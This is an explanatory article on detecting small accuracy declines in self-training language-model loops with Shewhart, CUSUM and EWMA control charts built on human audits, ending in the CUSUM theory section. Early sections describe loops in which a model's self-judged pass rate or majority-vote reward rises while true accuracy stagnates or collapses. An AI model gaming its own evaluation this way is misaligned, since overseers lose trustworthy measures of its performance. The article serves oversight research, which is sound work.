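# Detecting small accuracy losses across self-training rounds with CUSUM and EWMA control charts

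## Self-training rounds, human audits and losses too small to see in one round

Self-training improves a machine-learning model with data that the model itself produces. A language model answers a batch of questions, an automatic rule picks out the answers that look right, and further training on those answers yields a new version of the model, which then answers the next batch. Developers like the method because it needs few or no human labels, but with so little human input, the model can get slightly worse without anything in the loop showing it. People can check some of the outputs by hand, but a sample of affordable size is too noisy to reveal a loss of a few percentage points. Factory engineers developed control charts for a similar problem a century ago. Two types of control chart, the cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), combine weak evidence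 from successive checks until there is enough to justify an alarm.

### How a round works

A round is one cycle of self-training. The current model produces data, a filter keeps part of it, and training on that part produces a saved model, called a checkpoint. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call these stages data acquisition, data selection and model optimization. They add answer refinement at the time of use and a layer of automatic evaluation. They count a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation and each round builds on earlier ones, even if it uses outside parts such as a teacher model or an automatic verifier.

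In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems without showing it any correct answers. The model answers each problem in a small batch many times (they used 16 problems and 32 answers per problem). For each problem, a program treats the most common final result as the correct one, and this machine-made label is called a pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The model then takes one training step toward the rewarded answers before starting the next batch. There may be hundreds of these steps between one saved checkpoint and the next.

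This works well at first. On two of the three training sets, the loop reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out tests as training with the true answers, because the answer a model gives most often tends to be right.

### Why the loop's own scores can stay high

The reward in that loop measures agreement, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the maximum. In longer runs, Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump while held-out accuracy collapsed.

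Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when majority voting produces wrong labels. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly with probability ρ on each try, the chance that the majority of m tries differs from the answer the model favors is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). More votes therefore make the pseudo-label more stable, but this helps only if ρ is above one half. With 33 votes, a model that is right 70% of the time produces the correct label in at least 92% of cases, while one that is right 30% of the time produces the wrong label just as often, with a majority that looks just as decisive. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong favorite cannot in general be identified without outside supervision.

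Training can then entrench the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more frequent in the next batch, which raises its share of the vote and makes the next pseudo-label seem even more reliable.

Replacing the vote with a judge leaves the same problem if the judge only checks whether an answer seems right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had models answer grade-school math problems, judge their own answers and train on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured against true answers that neither the judge nor the training used, stayed at 0.20. Zhou had held accuracy low by suppressing the models' written reasoning. With the reasoning restored, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the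 model's error rate, because no pass rate exceeds 100%, but a model that errs 10% of the time could still lose three points of accuracy without any drop in its pass rate.

Some automatic checks work better. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted about 1%. This check is limited by the judge's own ability to solve the problem, however, and may weaken if the loop trains the judge along with the model.

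### Fresh labels, and how often studies collect them

In a human audit, people take a fresh random sample of outputs from the checkpoint under test, mark each one right or wrong, and count the errors. The loop must not have used the audited items or their labels for training or selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, add that the grader must not share the systematic errors of the loop's judge, because the measured gains would then partly reflect the judge's bias.

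Their paper also gives the best available count of how often self-improvement loops are audited. In October 2026 they coded 114 studies of self-improving AI systems. In 90 of them, the researchers describe their own loop as recursive self-improvement. A "per-round audit" appears in 39 of the 90 (43%) and in 40% of all 114. That category includes audits at scheduled checkpoints and held-out scores for a single updated component, so the share with an audit every round may well be lower. Many of the loops rewrite prompts or program code around a fixed model instead of retraining it.

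An AI assistant did much of the coding, so the figure of about four in ten calls for some caution. A human independently coded a random sample of 29 studies, and a third reader settled the disagreements. The share in that sample was 45%, with an interval from 28% to 62%, which is roughly consistent with the original figure.

Only one of the 90 studies relies on human raters alone for its grades. Another 57 use reference labels or tests that a computer can run, and 19 mix several kinds of grader. Only 10 of the 90 report both the loop's own score and an audit score for the same rounds, which would show whether one rises while the other falls.

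### What one audit of 100 outputs can show

Suppose a model has a baseline error rate of 10%, the rate that counts as no decline. After every round, people audit 100 fresh outputs. At some round, called the onset, the error rate rises to 13% and stays there. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, but the loss would matter in practice because users would see 30% more errors.

If the outputs are independent random draws, the number of errors in an audit of n outputs follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. At the baseline, with n = 100 and p = 0.10, the mean is 10 errors and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 3. Each error in 100 outputs is one percentage point, so the loss of three points equals one standard deviation of a single audit.

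A difference of one standard deviation is weak evidence of a decline. With no decline, about one audit in five shows 13 or more errors. After the decline begins, nearly one in four shows 10 or fewer, which gives no sign that accuracy has fallen. Even a count of exactly 13 is only about 1.6 times as probable after the decline as before it.

Each audit has to be compared with the baseline, because comparing it with the previous audit makes a lasting rise in errors harder to detect. The difference between two audits carries the noise of both, so its standard deviation is about 4.2 points. A lasting rise also affects only one comparison between neighboring rounds, since from the second bad round on, both audits come from a model with 13% errors.

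A larger audit would help, but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it from three points to one takes 900 labels per round, nine times as many. The loss would then be three standard deviations above the baseline.

### Shewhart's chart

A control chart turns this kind of checking into a rule. It updates a statistic after every audit and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold fixed in advance. In the oldest form, the Shewhart chart, the statistic is the latest audit result. The threshold is usually three standard deviations from the baseline, which here means 10 + 3 × 3 = 19% errors. Factory charts normally have a lower limit too, but this example needs only the upper one because a fall in the error rate is no cause for alarm. False alarms are rare at this threshold, about one in 740 audits under the normal approximation to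 the binomial.

The same distance makes the chart slow to signal. After the onset, audits average 13%, and the threshold is still six points higher, or two standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, each audit independently has a 0.0228 probability of exceeding the threshold, so the expected wait is 1/0.0228, or about 44 rounds.

That is an average, and the spread around it is wide. The chance of no alarm after 20 rounds is 63%. Many self-training runs end long before round 20. Zhou's longest had five rounds, although a robotics loop that Chen and colleagues discuss ran for 123.

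The normal approximation is somewhat rough here because the binomial distribution has a longer tail on the high side and its standard deviation grows to almost 3.4 points at a 13% error rate. An exact calculation, with an alarm at 20 or more errors, still gives a long wait of about 31 rounds. It also gives more frequent false alarms, about one in 505 audits.

The Shewhart chart detects large losses very well. If the error rate jumped to 19%, about half of all audits would exceed the threshold, and the chart would take two rounds on average to catch the change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the theory, reports that for a given limit on false alarms, the chart maximizes the chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. A small loss that isn't caught immediately requires a different method.

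### Why adding up audits should do better

Suppose four audits in a row find 14, 16, 13 and 15 errors. The Shewhart chart checks each count separately against the threshold of 19, so it gives no signal. Anyone looking at the four counts together would suspect a loss of accuracy.

Adding up the errors from several audits makes a small loss easier to detect. After the loss begins, each audit finds on average three more errors than expected at the baseline, so the excess grows to 3r over r rounds. The standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, to about 3√r, because high and low counts partly cancel. The excess is therefore about √r standard deviations. After four rounds, it is 12 errors with a standard deviation of 6, and after nine rounds, it is 27 with a standard deviation of 9. Nine audits of 100 outputs together detect the loss as well as one audit of 900.

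A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with 15 simulated measurements that start with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises by a little more than one standard deviation after the seventh value, but none of the values crosses a Shewhart limit. The running sum of deviations from 50 stays close to zero for the first seven values, then climbs to 70 by the last.

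However, nobody knows in advance when to start adding. Suppose 20 healthy rounds come before the nine bad ones and the sum includes all 29. The expected excess is still 27 errors, but the noise has grown to about 16, so the excess is now 1.7 standard deviations instead of three. The longer a model stays healthy, the harder it is to detect a later decline from a plain sum. A useful chart therefore has to accumulate recent evidence and discount or discard older evidence. The CUSUM restarts at zero whenever its sum turns negative, and the EWMA gives older audits less and less weight. For a shift of one standard deviation, the same chapter lists an average wait of 43.89 samples for a Shewhart chart and 10.38 for a CUSUM, with false alarms slightly rarer on the CUSUM.

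Control charts came from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the first one in a short internal memo in May 1924. E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* in 1954, and S. W. Roberts introduced the EWMA in 1959, calling it a geometric moving average. In 1963, Albert Shiryaev formulated the search for the fastest possible alarm as a mathematical problem. Gary Lorden gave the problem a worst-case form in 1971, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM solves this version exactly.

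Nobody seems to have published a CUSUM or EWMA chart of human audits from a self-training loop. In the closest work, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) applied both charts and a related method to checkpoints of small image models during ordinary training, using signals that need no labels, such as the training loss. The images came from a generator with known settings, so Kakati could measure when each model began to lose what it had learned. Even the best pairing of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. Most of the signals kept improving while the models got worse.

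## False alarms and detection delay

A control chart with a low threshold raises alarms about models that are fine, and one with a high threshold lets a real decline run on. Statisticians study this trade as the quickest-detection problem. Audit results X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on arrive one per round, each a count of errors, and the decline has its onset at an unknown round ν. A stopping rule decides after each audit whether to raise an alarm, using only the audits made so far. If the alarm comes at a round τ earlier than ν, it is false. Otherwise the detection delay is τ − ν rounds, so the delay is zero when the first bad audit triggers the alarm. (The waits given earlier for the Shewhart chart include that audit and are therefore one higher.)

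Lowering a chart's threshold shortens the detection delay but makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose the Shewhart chart from the running example had its threshold at 16% errors instead of 19%. Under the normal approximation, the average wait to detect a rise from 10% to 13% errors would fall from 44 audits to about 6. But a model with no decline would set off an alarm once in 44 audits instead of once in 740.

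### False alarms over the years and within one run

The traditional measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of audits before an alarm when the error rate never rises. It is written E∞[τ], where ∞ means that the rise never occurs. An ARL of 340 means one false alarm per 340 audits on average, if the chart restarts after each alarm. A factory that runs the same line for years can plan its inspections around the ARL.

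A self-training run of 10 to 50 rounds ends long before audit 340, so the average depends mostly on rounds that will never take place. A planner needs to know how likely the chart is to raise an alarm before the run ends if the model stays healthy. For a run of T rounds, this probability is P∞(τ ≤ T). Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, base their formulation on it because real monitoring has an end and a single false alarm can have serious consequences. They also note that with a fixed threshold, this probability approaches 100% as the run gets longer. A threshold that is safe for 20 rounds may therefore be too low if someone extends the run to 200.

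Manufacturers have the same difficulty with short production runs. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) replaces the ARL with a truncated version, which records a run length of I + 1 if none of the I inspections in a production run raises an alarm. A typical target for a healthy process is a truncated ARL equal to I, which the paper describes as roughly one signal per run, but the definition implies far fewer. With 20 inspections and a constant chance of a false alarm at each, a truncated ARL of 20 corresponds to only a 9% chance of any false alarm during the run, and stating that probability directly leaves less room for misreading.

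If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every audit, the number of audits until the first false alarm has a geometric distribution. The chance of a false alarm within T audits is then close to 1 − exp(−T/ARL), where ARL, the average run length, is the mean of that distribution. With an ARL of 340 and one audit in each of 20 rounds, this gives 1 − exp(−20/340), or about 6%.

| ARL without a decline | Within 10 rounds | Within 20 rounds | Within 50 rounds |
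|---|---|---|---|
| 100 audits | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 340 audits | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| 1,000 audits | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A planner who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm during a run needs an average run length (ARL) of about 390 rounds for a 20-round run and 975 for a 50-round run. A team that trains many models can also use the ARL to estimate how often false alarms will occur. At an ARL of 340, the team should expect about one false alarm in every 17 healthy runs of 20 rounds.

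### When the conversion fails

For a chart with memory, the geometric distribution only approximates the time to a false alarm. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) report in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* that, for independent and identically distributed observations, the approximation becomes accurate for the most popular charts as false alarms become rare. Even then, a chart that starts from zero needs a few rounds to build up, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance of a false alarm early in a run. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky (2015) emphasize in *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* that, with dependent or changing data, a long ARL no longer ensures a small chance of a false alarm in any given stretch of rounds.

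A rule can have a long average run length (ARL) and still raise a false alarm early in most healthy runs. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of raising an alarm at the first audit, whatever the audit finds, and otherwise uses a chart with an ARL of 3,400. Its ARL is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3,400, or about 341 audits, yet nine in ten healthy runs end in a false alarm at round 1. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) uses a rule of this kind to show that a limit on the ARL cannot support a theorem about the extra delay from skipped labels. Cao instead requires the chance of a false alarm within the first m rounds to be at most m/A for a chosen constant A.

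An uncertain baseline can raise the average run length (ARL) without making early false alarms less likely. An estimated error rate that is too low causes early false alarms, while one that is too high leads to very long runs without an alarm, which pull up the average. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) describes an EWMA chart for process variance with a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 samples. When the baseline variance is known, the ARL is about 3,450, which matches the formula relating ARL to the chance of a false alarm. When the variance is estimated from a preliminary sample, the same 25% chance corresponds to an ARL of about 6,800, for which the formula would give only 14%.

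False alarms can exceed the predicted rate when the supposedly healthy cases also change. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies a detection rule to blood tests taken after heart attacks. At an ARL of about 180 measurements, the formula predicts alarms within 60 measurements for 28% of patients with stable potassium levels, but the rule raised alarms for 39% of survivors. At a stricter setting, with an ARL of about 1,203, the predicted share fell to 5%, but the observed share fell only to 23%. The paper attributes the difference to changes in survivors' potassium levels, which were smaller but still present. The accuracy of a model that keeps training between audits may be no steadier, even if it never falls enough to matter.

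If the chance that the chart exceeds its threshold at any given round is at most α, the chance of a false alarm within m rounds is at most mα, however the rounds depend on one another. This is because the chance that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) uses this bound to derive that the average run length (ARL) is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. Setting α to 0.25% keeps the chance of a false alarm in a 20-round run to at most 5% and ensures an ARL of at least 200. If the rounds are independent, the ARL is 400.

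### Three definitions of delay

The delay depends on when the decline begins and on what the earlier audits happened to show. Three classic definitions treat these unknowns differently.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, defined worst-case delay as the largest value of E[(τ − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X(ν−1)] over every onset ν and every possible history before it. This is the longest average wait a planner could face, with false alarms counted as zero delay, as the plus sign indicates. In a self-training loop, a bad history might be a series of unusually clean audits just before the onset, which would pull down a running average and leave it further to climb.

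Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, kept Lorden's worst-case onset but averaged over the audit histories that had not yet produced an alarm, instead of taking the worst one. His measure of delay is the largest value of E[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν] over all ν, which is the average wait for an alarm when the decline starts at the least favorable round. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer it in practice because they consider Lorden's version too pessimistic. Both criteria are normally used with a minimum ARL, since a rule that always raises an alarm at once would have no delay.

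For a CUSUM, the two definitions give the same delay. The chart starts at zero and cannot go lower, so the worst case is a decline that begins in the first round. Simulating a model that is bad from the start therefore gives both delays.

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, treated the onset of a decline as random and minimized the mean detection delay for a fixed probability of a false alarm. The usual assumption is that a healthy model has the same chance ρ of starting to decline in each round. This version suits a team that has run enough similar loops to estimate ρ. Its false-alarm probability, P(τ < ν), is the chance that the alarm time τ comes before the onset ν, averaged over all possible onsets, so it differs from the chance of an alarm in a run with no decline.

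Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, replace Shiryaev's false-alarm probability with the average number of time steps by which the alarm comes too early, reasoning that a slightly early alarm does little harm. This makes sense when an alarm starts preparations for an imminent change. In a self-training loop, though, people normally respond to an alarm by looking for a fault in the current checkpoint. If the decline hasn't started, they will find nothing, whether it is two rounds away or twenty.

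Some delays can also be much longer than the average, which matters when a run has a fixed end. Huang and Veeravalli define latency as the smallest number of rounds d for which the chance of still having no alarm after d audits is below a chosen limit, whenever the decline begins. They consider only declines that begin early enough to leave d rounds before the end. The Shewhart chart with its threshold at 19% errors has an average wait of 44 audits, but its latency is 100 rounds if the limit is 10%. For catching a decline within a 20-round run, the chance of an alarm in those 20 rounds is a more useful measure.

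### How much evidence an audit contains

To find out how short the delay can be, one needs a measure of evidence. The standard choice is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a result is under the decline than under the baseline. Throughout this section, logarithms are natural. In the running example, a wrong output is 0.13/0.10 = 1.3 times as probable after the decline, so each error adds ln 1.3 = 0.262. A correct output is slightly less probable, and each one adds ln(0.87/0.90) = −0.034. For an audit of 100 outputs with k errors, the total is

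0.262k − 0.034(100 − k), or about 0.296k − 3.39.

The total is positive from 12 errors up. An audit with 10 errors gives −0.43 and one with 13 gives +0.46.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the evidence from separate audits can be added. The four audits in the earlier example, with 14, 16, 13 and 15 errors, contribute 0.76, 1.35, 0.46 and 1.05, which sum to 3.62. The four results together are therefore e^3.62, or about 37, times as probable with an error rate of 13% throughout as with one of 10%.

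This does not mean that a decline is 37 times as likely as no decline, because the odds also depend on how common declines are. Shiryaev's method accounts for this by raising the probability of a decline from p to p + (1 − p)ρ before each audit, to allow for a decline starting in the new round. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the audit. If the four audits are the first of a run and ρ is 5%, the probability of a decline rises to 10%, 40%, 54% and 79%. If ρ is 1%, the same audits bring it to only 39%. Shiryaev's optimal rule raises an alarm when this probability crosses a threshold, so a wrong guess about ρ can change when the alarm is raised.

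The average log-likelihood ratio per label after the decline is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For error rates p₀ before and p₁ after, it is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.13, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio rises after the decline by an average of 0.0341 − 0.0295, or about 0.0046 per label and 0.46 per audit of 100 labels. Before the decline, it falls by about 0.43 per audit on average. A chart can use this change of direction to detect the decline.

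The evidence is noisy, however. The standard deviation of a single audit's contribution is about 1, twice the average gain, so about one audit in three still lowers the sum after the decline. The divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the accuracy loss. If the error rate rose only to 11.5%, half the original increase, an audit of 100 would add 0.12 to the sum on average, and the evidence would take nearly four times as long to build up.

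### A lower limit on delay

A rule that raises a false alarm only once in A audits must require evidence that a healthy model rarely produces by chance, which means a likelihood ratio of roughly A, or a log-likelihood ratio of ln A. After the accuracy loss begins, the log-likelihood ratio grows by D per observation, so detection takes about (ln A)/D observations.

Lorden proved a bound of this form for his criterion, and Tze Leung Lai later extended it to Pollak's. As stated in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, every rule with an ARL of at least A has a worst-case delay of at least

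((ln A)/D) × (1 + o(1)).

The term o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. Under this formula, making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. Multiplying the ARL by ten adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the required evidence, which takes five more audits in the running example.

The formula predicts delay poorly for a short run because the correction is still large. For example, an ARL of 340 audits, with 100 outputs per audit, is equivalent to 34,000 labels. Counted in audits, the bound without its correction is (ln 340)/0.461, or 12.6 rounds. Counted in labels, it is (ln 34,000)/0.00461, or about 2,260 labels, which is 22.6 rounds. The results differ by ten rounds only because the unit of time changed, since the data and the false-alarm rate are the same.

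The gap comes from the factor of 100 inside the logarithm, which adds ln 100 = 4.6 to a required total of 5.8. This addition becomes negligible in the limit of extremely rare false alarms, so the theorem holds in either unit. But the two answers would agree to within 10% only at an ARL of 10²⁰ rounds.

The truncated formula can give a longer delay than a real chart achieves. The textbook CUSUM mentioned earlier takes 10.38 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation in normally distributed data, where the divergence is exactly 0.5 per sample. Its ARL is above the Shewhart chart's 370, so the formula gives at least (ln 370)/0.5, or 11.8 samples. This does not contradict the theorem, because the formula omits a correction that is negative and too large to ignore at this scale. The formula is useful for comparing designs, such as the effect of a smaller loss or a stricter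 false-alarm limit, but finding the delay itself requires an exact calculation or a simulation of the chart.

Bounds for finite runs don't remove the problem. Huang and Veeravalli's lower bound on latency includes the horizon T and the false-alarm limit directly, and replaces D with a larger quantity, here ln 1.01, or 0.00995 per label. For 20 rounds, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a late one, the leading terms give about 6 rounds counted in audits and 10.5 counted in labels. Their theorem, too, is exact only as T grows. In their simulations, with horizons from 5,000 to 100,000 observations, the bound was well below the latencies their rules achieved.

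They also propose a CUSUM with a threshold that rises over time, which keeps the false-alarm chance below its limit however long the run lasts. This guarantee slows detection in a short run. With a 5% limit, the threshold at round 20 is at least 8.3 for any setting of the rule, and evidence accumulating at 0.46 per audit takes about 18 audits to reach it. If the number of rounds is known in advance, a constant threshold fitted to that number can be lower.

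### Measuring run length and delay on short records

Calculations like these rely on assumptions about the data. A team with records of past loops could instead run a chart over them and see when it raises an alarm, but short records distort the average time to a false alarm. Many healthy runs end before the chart raises an alarm, and averaging only the observed alarm times leaves out these runs, which would have gone longest without one.

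Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, use the Kaplan–Meier method from medicine to estimate the average run length (ARL) and the average detection delay. Clinical studies often end while some patients are still alive, and the method uses the fact that these patients survived at least that long. In place of a patient's death, they use an alarm, and they stop observing a record when it ends or a real change begins. At each round with an alarm, they multiply the estimated chance of no alarm so far by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of records with an alarm at that round and n is the number still under observation. The area under the resulting curve estimates the ARL. The same method, with time counted from the onset of the change, estimates the average delay.

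Suppose a team has ten healthy runs of 20 rounds, with false alarms at round 5 in one run and round 12 in another. Averaging the two alarm times gives an ARL of 8.5. The Kaplan–Meier curve is at 1 until round 5, 0.9 until round 12 and 0.8 until round 20. The area under it, 17.7, is a better estimate but still far too low, because it can't exceed the length of the longest record. If the chance of a false alarm is constant, a better method is to count the audits in each run up to its alarm or its end, then divide the total, 177, by the two alarms, which gives about 89. The curve also gives a direct estimate of the chance of a false alarm within 20 rounds, which is 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

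Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that more records improve their estimate of the average run length (ARL) only if it does not require extrapolating beyond the lengths of the observed records. In simulations with records of at most 300 steps, every estimator they tried became unreliable as the true ARL approached 300. On 51,326 smartphone recordings of people's movements, their method compared six detectors, including a CUSUM and an EWMA, more steadily than averaging over the observed alarms did. Their preliminary attempt to estimate the false-alarm probability for random onsets, as in Shiryaev's version, failed.

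They also cite a finding that samples of 30 to 150 records can tolerate up to 90% of records without an event, if the records end at evenly spread times. A chart with an ARL of 340 would exceed even that limit, because about 94% of healthy 20-round runs would end without an alarm. The chance of ten such runs in a row without a false alarm is 55% at an ARL of 340 and still 14% at an ARL of 100. Until far more audited runs exist, a team has to calculate its threshold and use its records mainly to check whether the error counts fit the assumptions behind the calculation.

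## The CUSUM chart

Adding up evidence from several audits works only if the sum starts at the round when accuracy began to decline, which is unknown. After every audit, the CUSUM compares all possible starting rounds and uses the one that best fits the results.

The score of audit i, written ℓᵢ, is its log-likelihood ratio. A decline that begins at round j doesn't affect earlier audits, so those audits are equally likely with or without it. After n audits, the evidence for an onset at round j is therefore ℓⱼ + … + ℓₙ. The CUSUM statistic Wₙ is the largest of these sums over all j from 1 to n, or zero if all of them are negative.

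There is no need to recompute every sum after each audit. A new audit adds the same score to all the earlier sums, so their ranking stays the same, and the largest one becomes Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ. This gives the recursion

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0.

The chart raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold. Between audits, the team has to store only one number.

### Why the sum restarts at zero

When the sum falls to zero, a model that is still healthy explains the audits at least as well as a decline that began at any earlier point. The chart then starts again from zero, and only later audits count as evidence of a decline.

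In the running example, where errors rise from 10% to 13%, a run of 20 healthy rounds would lower the sum to about −8.6 without the restart. It would then take almost 19 bad audits just to bring the sum back to zero.

### The example, audit by audit

In the example, each error adds 0.262 to the sum and each correct output subtracts 0.034, so one error cancels nearly eight correct outputs. An audit with X errors in 100 outputs scores 0.296X − 3.39, which is zero at X = 11.44. The sum therefore tends to rise if the model's true error rate is above about 11.4% and fall if it is below that.

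The table shows the chart applied to an invented series of 14 audits. The model is healthy for the first six rounds and begins to decline in round 7. The threshold is 3.55, which corresponds to 12 errors above the break-even number. The sums use unrounded scores.

| Round | Errors in 100 | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +0.46 | 0.46 |
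| 5 | 8 | −1.02 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 7 (onset) | 14 | +0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 12 | +0.17 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 16 | +1.35 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 1.85 |
| 11 | 15 | +1.05 | 2.90 |
| 12 | 11 | −0.13 | 2.77 |
| 13 | 13 | +0.46 | 3.23 |
| 14 | 15 | +1.05 | 4.28 (alarm) |

The alarm came in round 14, a detection delay of seven rounds. No audit found more than 16 errors, so a Shewhart chart with its threshold at 19 would not have raised an alarm. The good audits in rounds 10 and 12 lowered the sum but didn't cancel the evidence from earlier rounds. A plain sum from round 1 would have reached only 2.61 by round 14, because the healthy rounds had lowered it to −1.68.

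The chart also gives an estimated onset, the round after the sum was last at zero. Here that is round 7, the true onset, but with data this noisy the estimate can easily be several rounds off.

### The standardized chart

Textbooks usually write the CUSUM in standard deviations, so that one set of tables serves every application. Subtract the baseline mean from each count and divide by the standard deviation to get z, which here is (X − 10)/3. The chart is then

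Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k),

with an alarm when Cₙ reaches h. The number k is the reference value, the amount by which an audit must exceed the baseline before it counts as evidence of decline. For normally distributed data, the likelihood ratio puts k halfway between the healthy mean and the declined one. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives k = 0.5 as a common default, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

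With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the chart adds the number of errors above 11.5 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 12. This is almost the same chart as the one in the table. The small difference in the break-even number, 11.5 against 11.44, arises because the table uses the binomial distribution. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives the binomial reference value per output as

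−ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))),

which is 0.0339/0.2963, or 11.44 errors per 100.

Machine-learning researchers often call the CUSUM chart the Page–Hinkley test. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the two forms are mathematically equivalent. They add that the machine-learning literature pays little attention to process variation, which determines what k and h mean in practice.

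### Siegmund's approximation

The statistician David Siegmund derived a short formula for the average run length (ARL) of a CUSUM on normally distributed data. Let δ be the true shift in standard deviations, with δ = 0 for a healthy model. Then

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δh′) + 2Δh′ − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and h′ = h + 1.166.

Δ is the average change in the sum per audit. The sum jumps from one audit to the next, so it usually passes the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and the 1.166 corrects for this. If Δ is zero, the formula becomes h′².

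For a healthy model with k = 0.5 and h = 4, Δ is −0.5 and h′ is 5.166. The formula gives (175.2 − 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 338 audits between false alarms. After the example's loss of one standard deviation, Δ is +0.5, and the formula gives (0.006 + 5.166 − 1)/0.5, or 8.3 audits. This count includes the first bad audit, so the average detection delay is 7.3 rounds.

The formula is accurate enough for planning. *XCHART Statement*, a documentation page for the SAS statistics software, lists run lengths of 335.37 and 8.38 for these settings. Hawkins gives another simple approximation that is usually within 3% of the true value.

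The Shewhart chart took 44 audits to detect the same loss, although its false alarms were rarer, at one in 740 audits. Raising h to 4.77 makes the comparison fair by giving the CUSUM an ARL of 740 too, and the CUSUM then needs 9.9 audits to detect the loss. The CUSUM is only slightly slower on large losses. If errors jumped to 19%, a CUSUM with h = 4 would take 2.19 audits on average, according to the SAS table, and the Shewhart chart would take two.

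Even a delay of eight audits may be too long near the end of a run. A decline that begins in round 15 of a 20-round run leaves six audits to catch it, so the run will often end before the alarm.

### What the binomial distribution changes

The binomial distribution's longer tail on the high side makes false alarms more frequent on the CUSUM chart, as it does on the Shewhart chart. With a threshold of 3.55, the ARL is about 230 audits when calculated with binomial probabilities, compared with 338 with normal ones. The chance of a false alarm in a 20-round run rises from about 6% to 8%.

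Raising the threshold from 3.55 to about 3.9 brings the ARL back to roughly 340, and detection then takes just under nine audits. In the table, the alarm would still have come in round 14. The correction matters more for a model with few errors. With a 2% baseline error rate and 100 outputs per audit, the distribution is about two and a half times as skewed, so a threshold based on the normal curve would be even less reliable.

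Whole-number counts also limit which ARLs are achievable, because moving the threshold slightly may not change which sequences of audits trigger an alarm. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence* therefore uses the smallest achievable ARL above its target of 500. The problem is greatest for charts that update after each item.

In a 1999 study of charts for proportions, Reynolds and Stoumbos found that updating after each item detects a rise in the proportion faster than grouping items into samples, even if the grouped chart is also a CUSUM. They assumed that people inspect every item and that the proportion can change between any two items. In a self-training loop, all 100 outputs in an audit come from one checkpoint, so the decline cannot begin partway through the audit, and the order in which people label the outputs carries no information about when it began. Updating after each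 label might still save some labels by raising the alarm before the audit ends, but the advantage that Reynolds and Stoumbos measured doesn't directly apply.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page introduced the CUSUM as a practical scheme, without proving that it was the best one. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), he and Shewhart wanted methods that were easy to use and performed well. Later proofs that the CUSUM was the best scheme concern Lorden's worst-case delay, the longest average wait over every onset and every earlier history.

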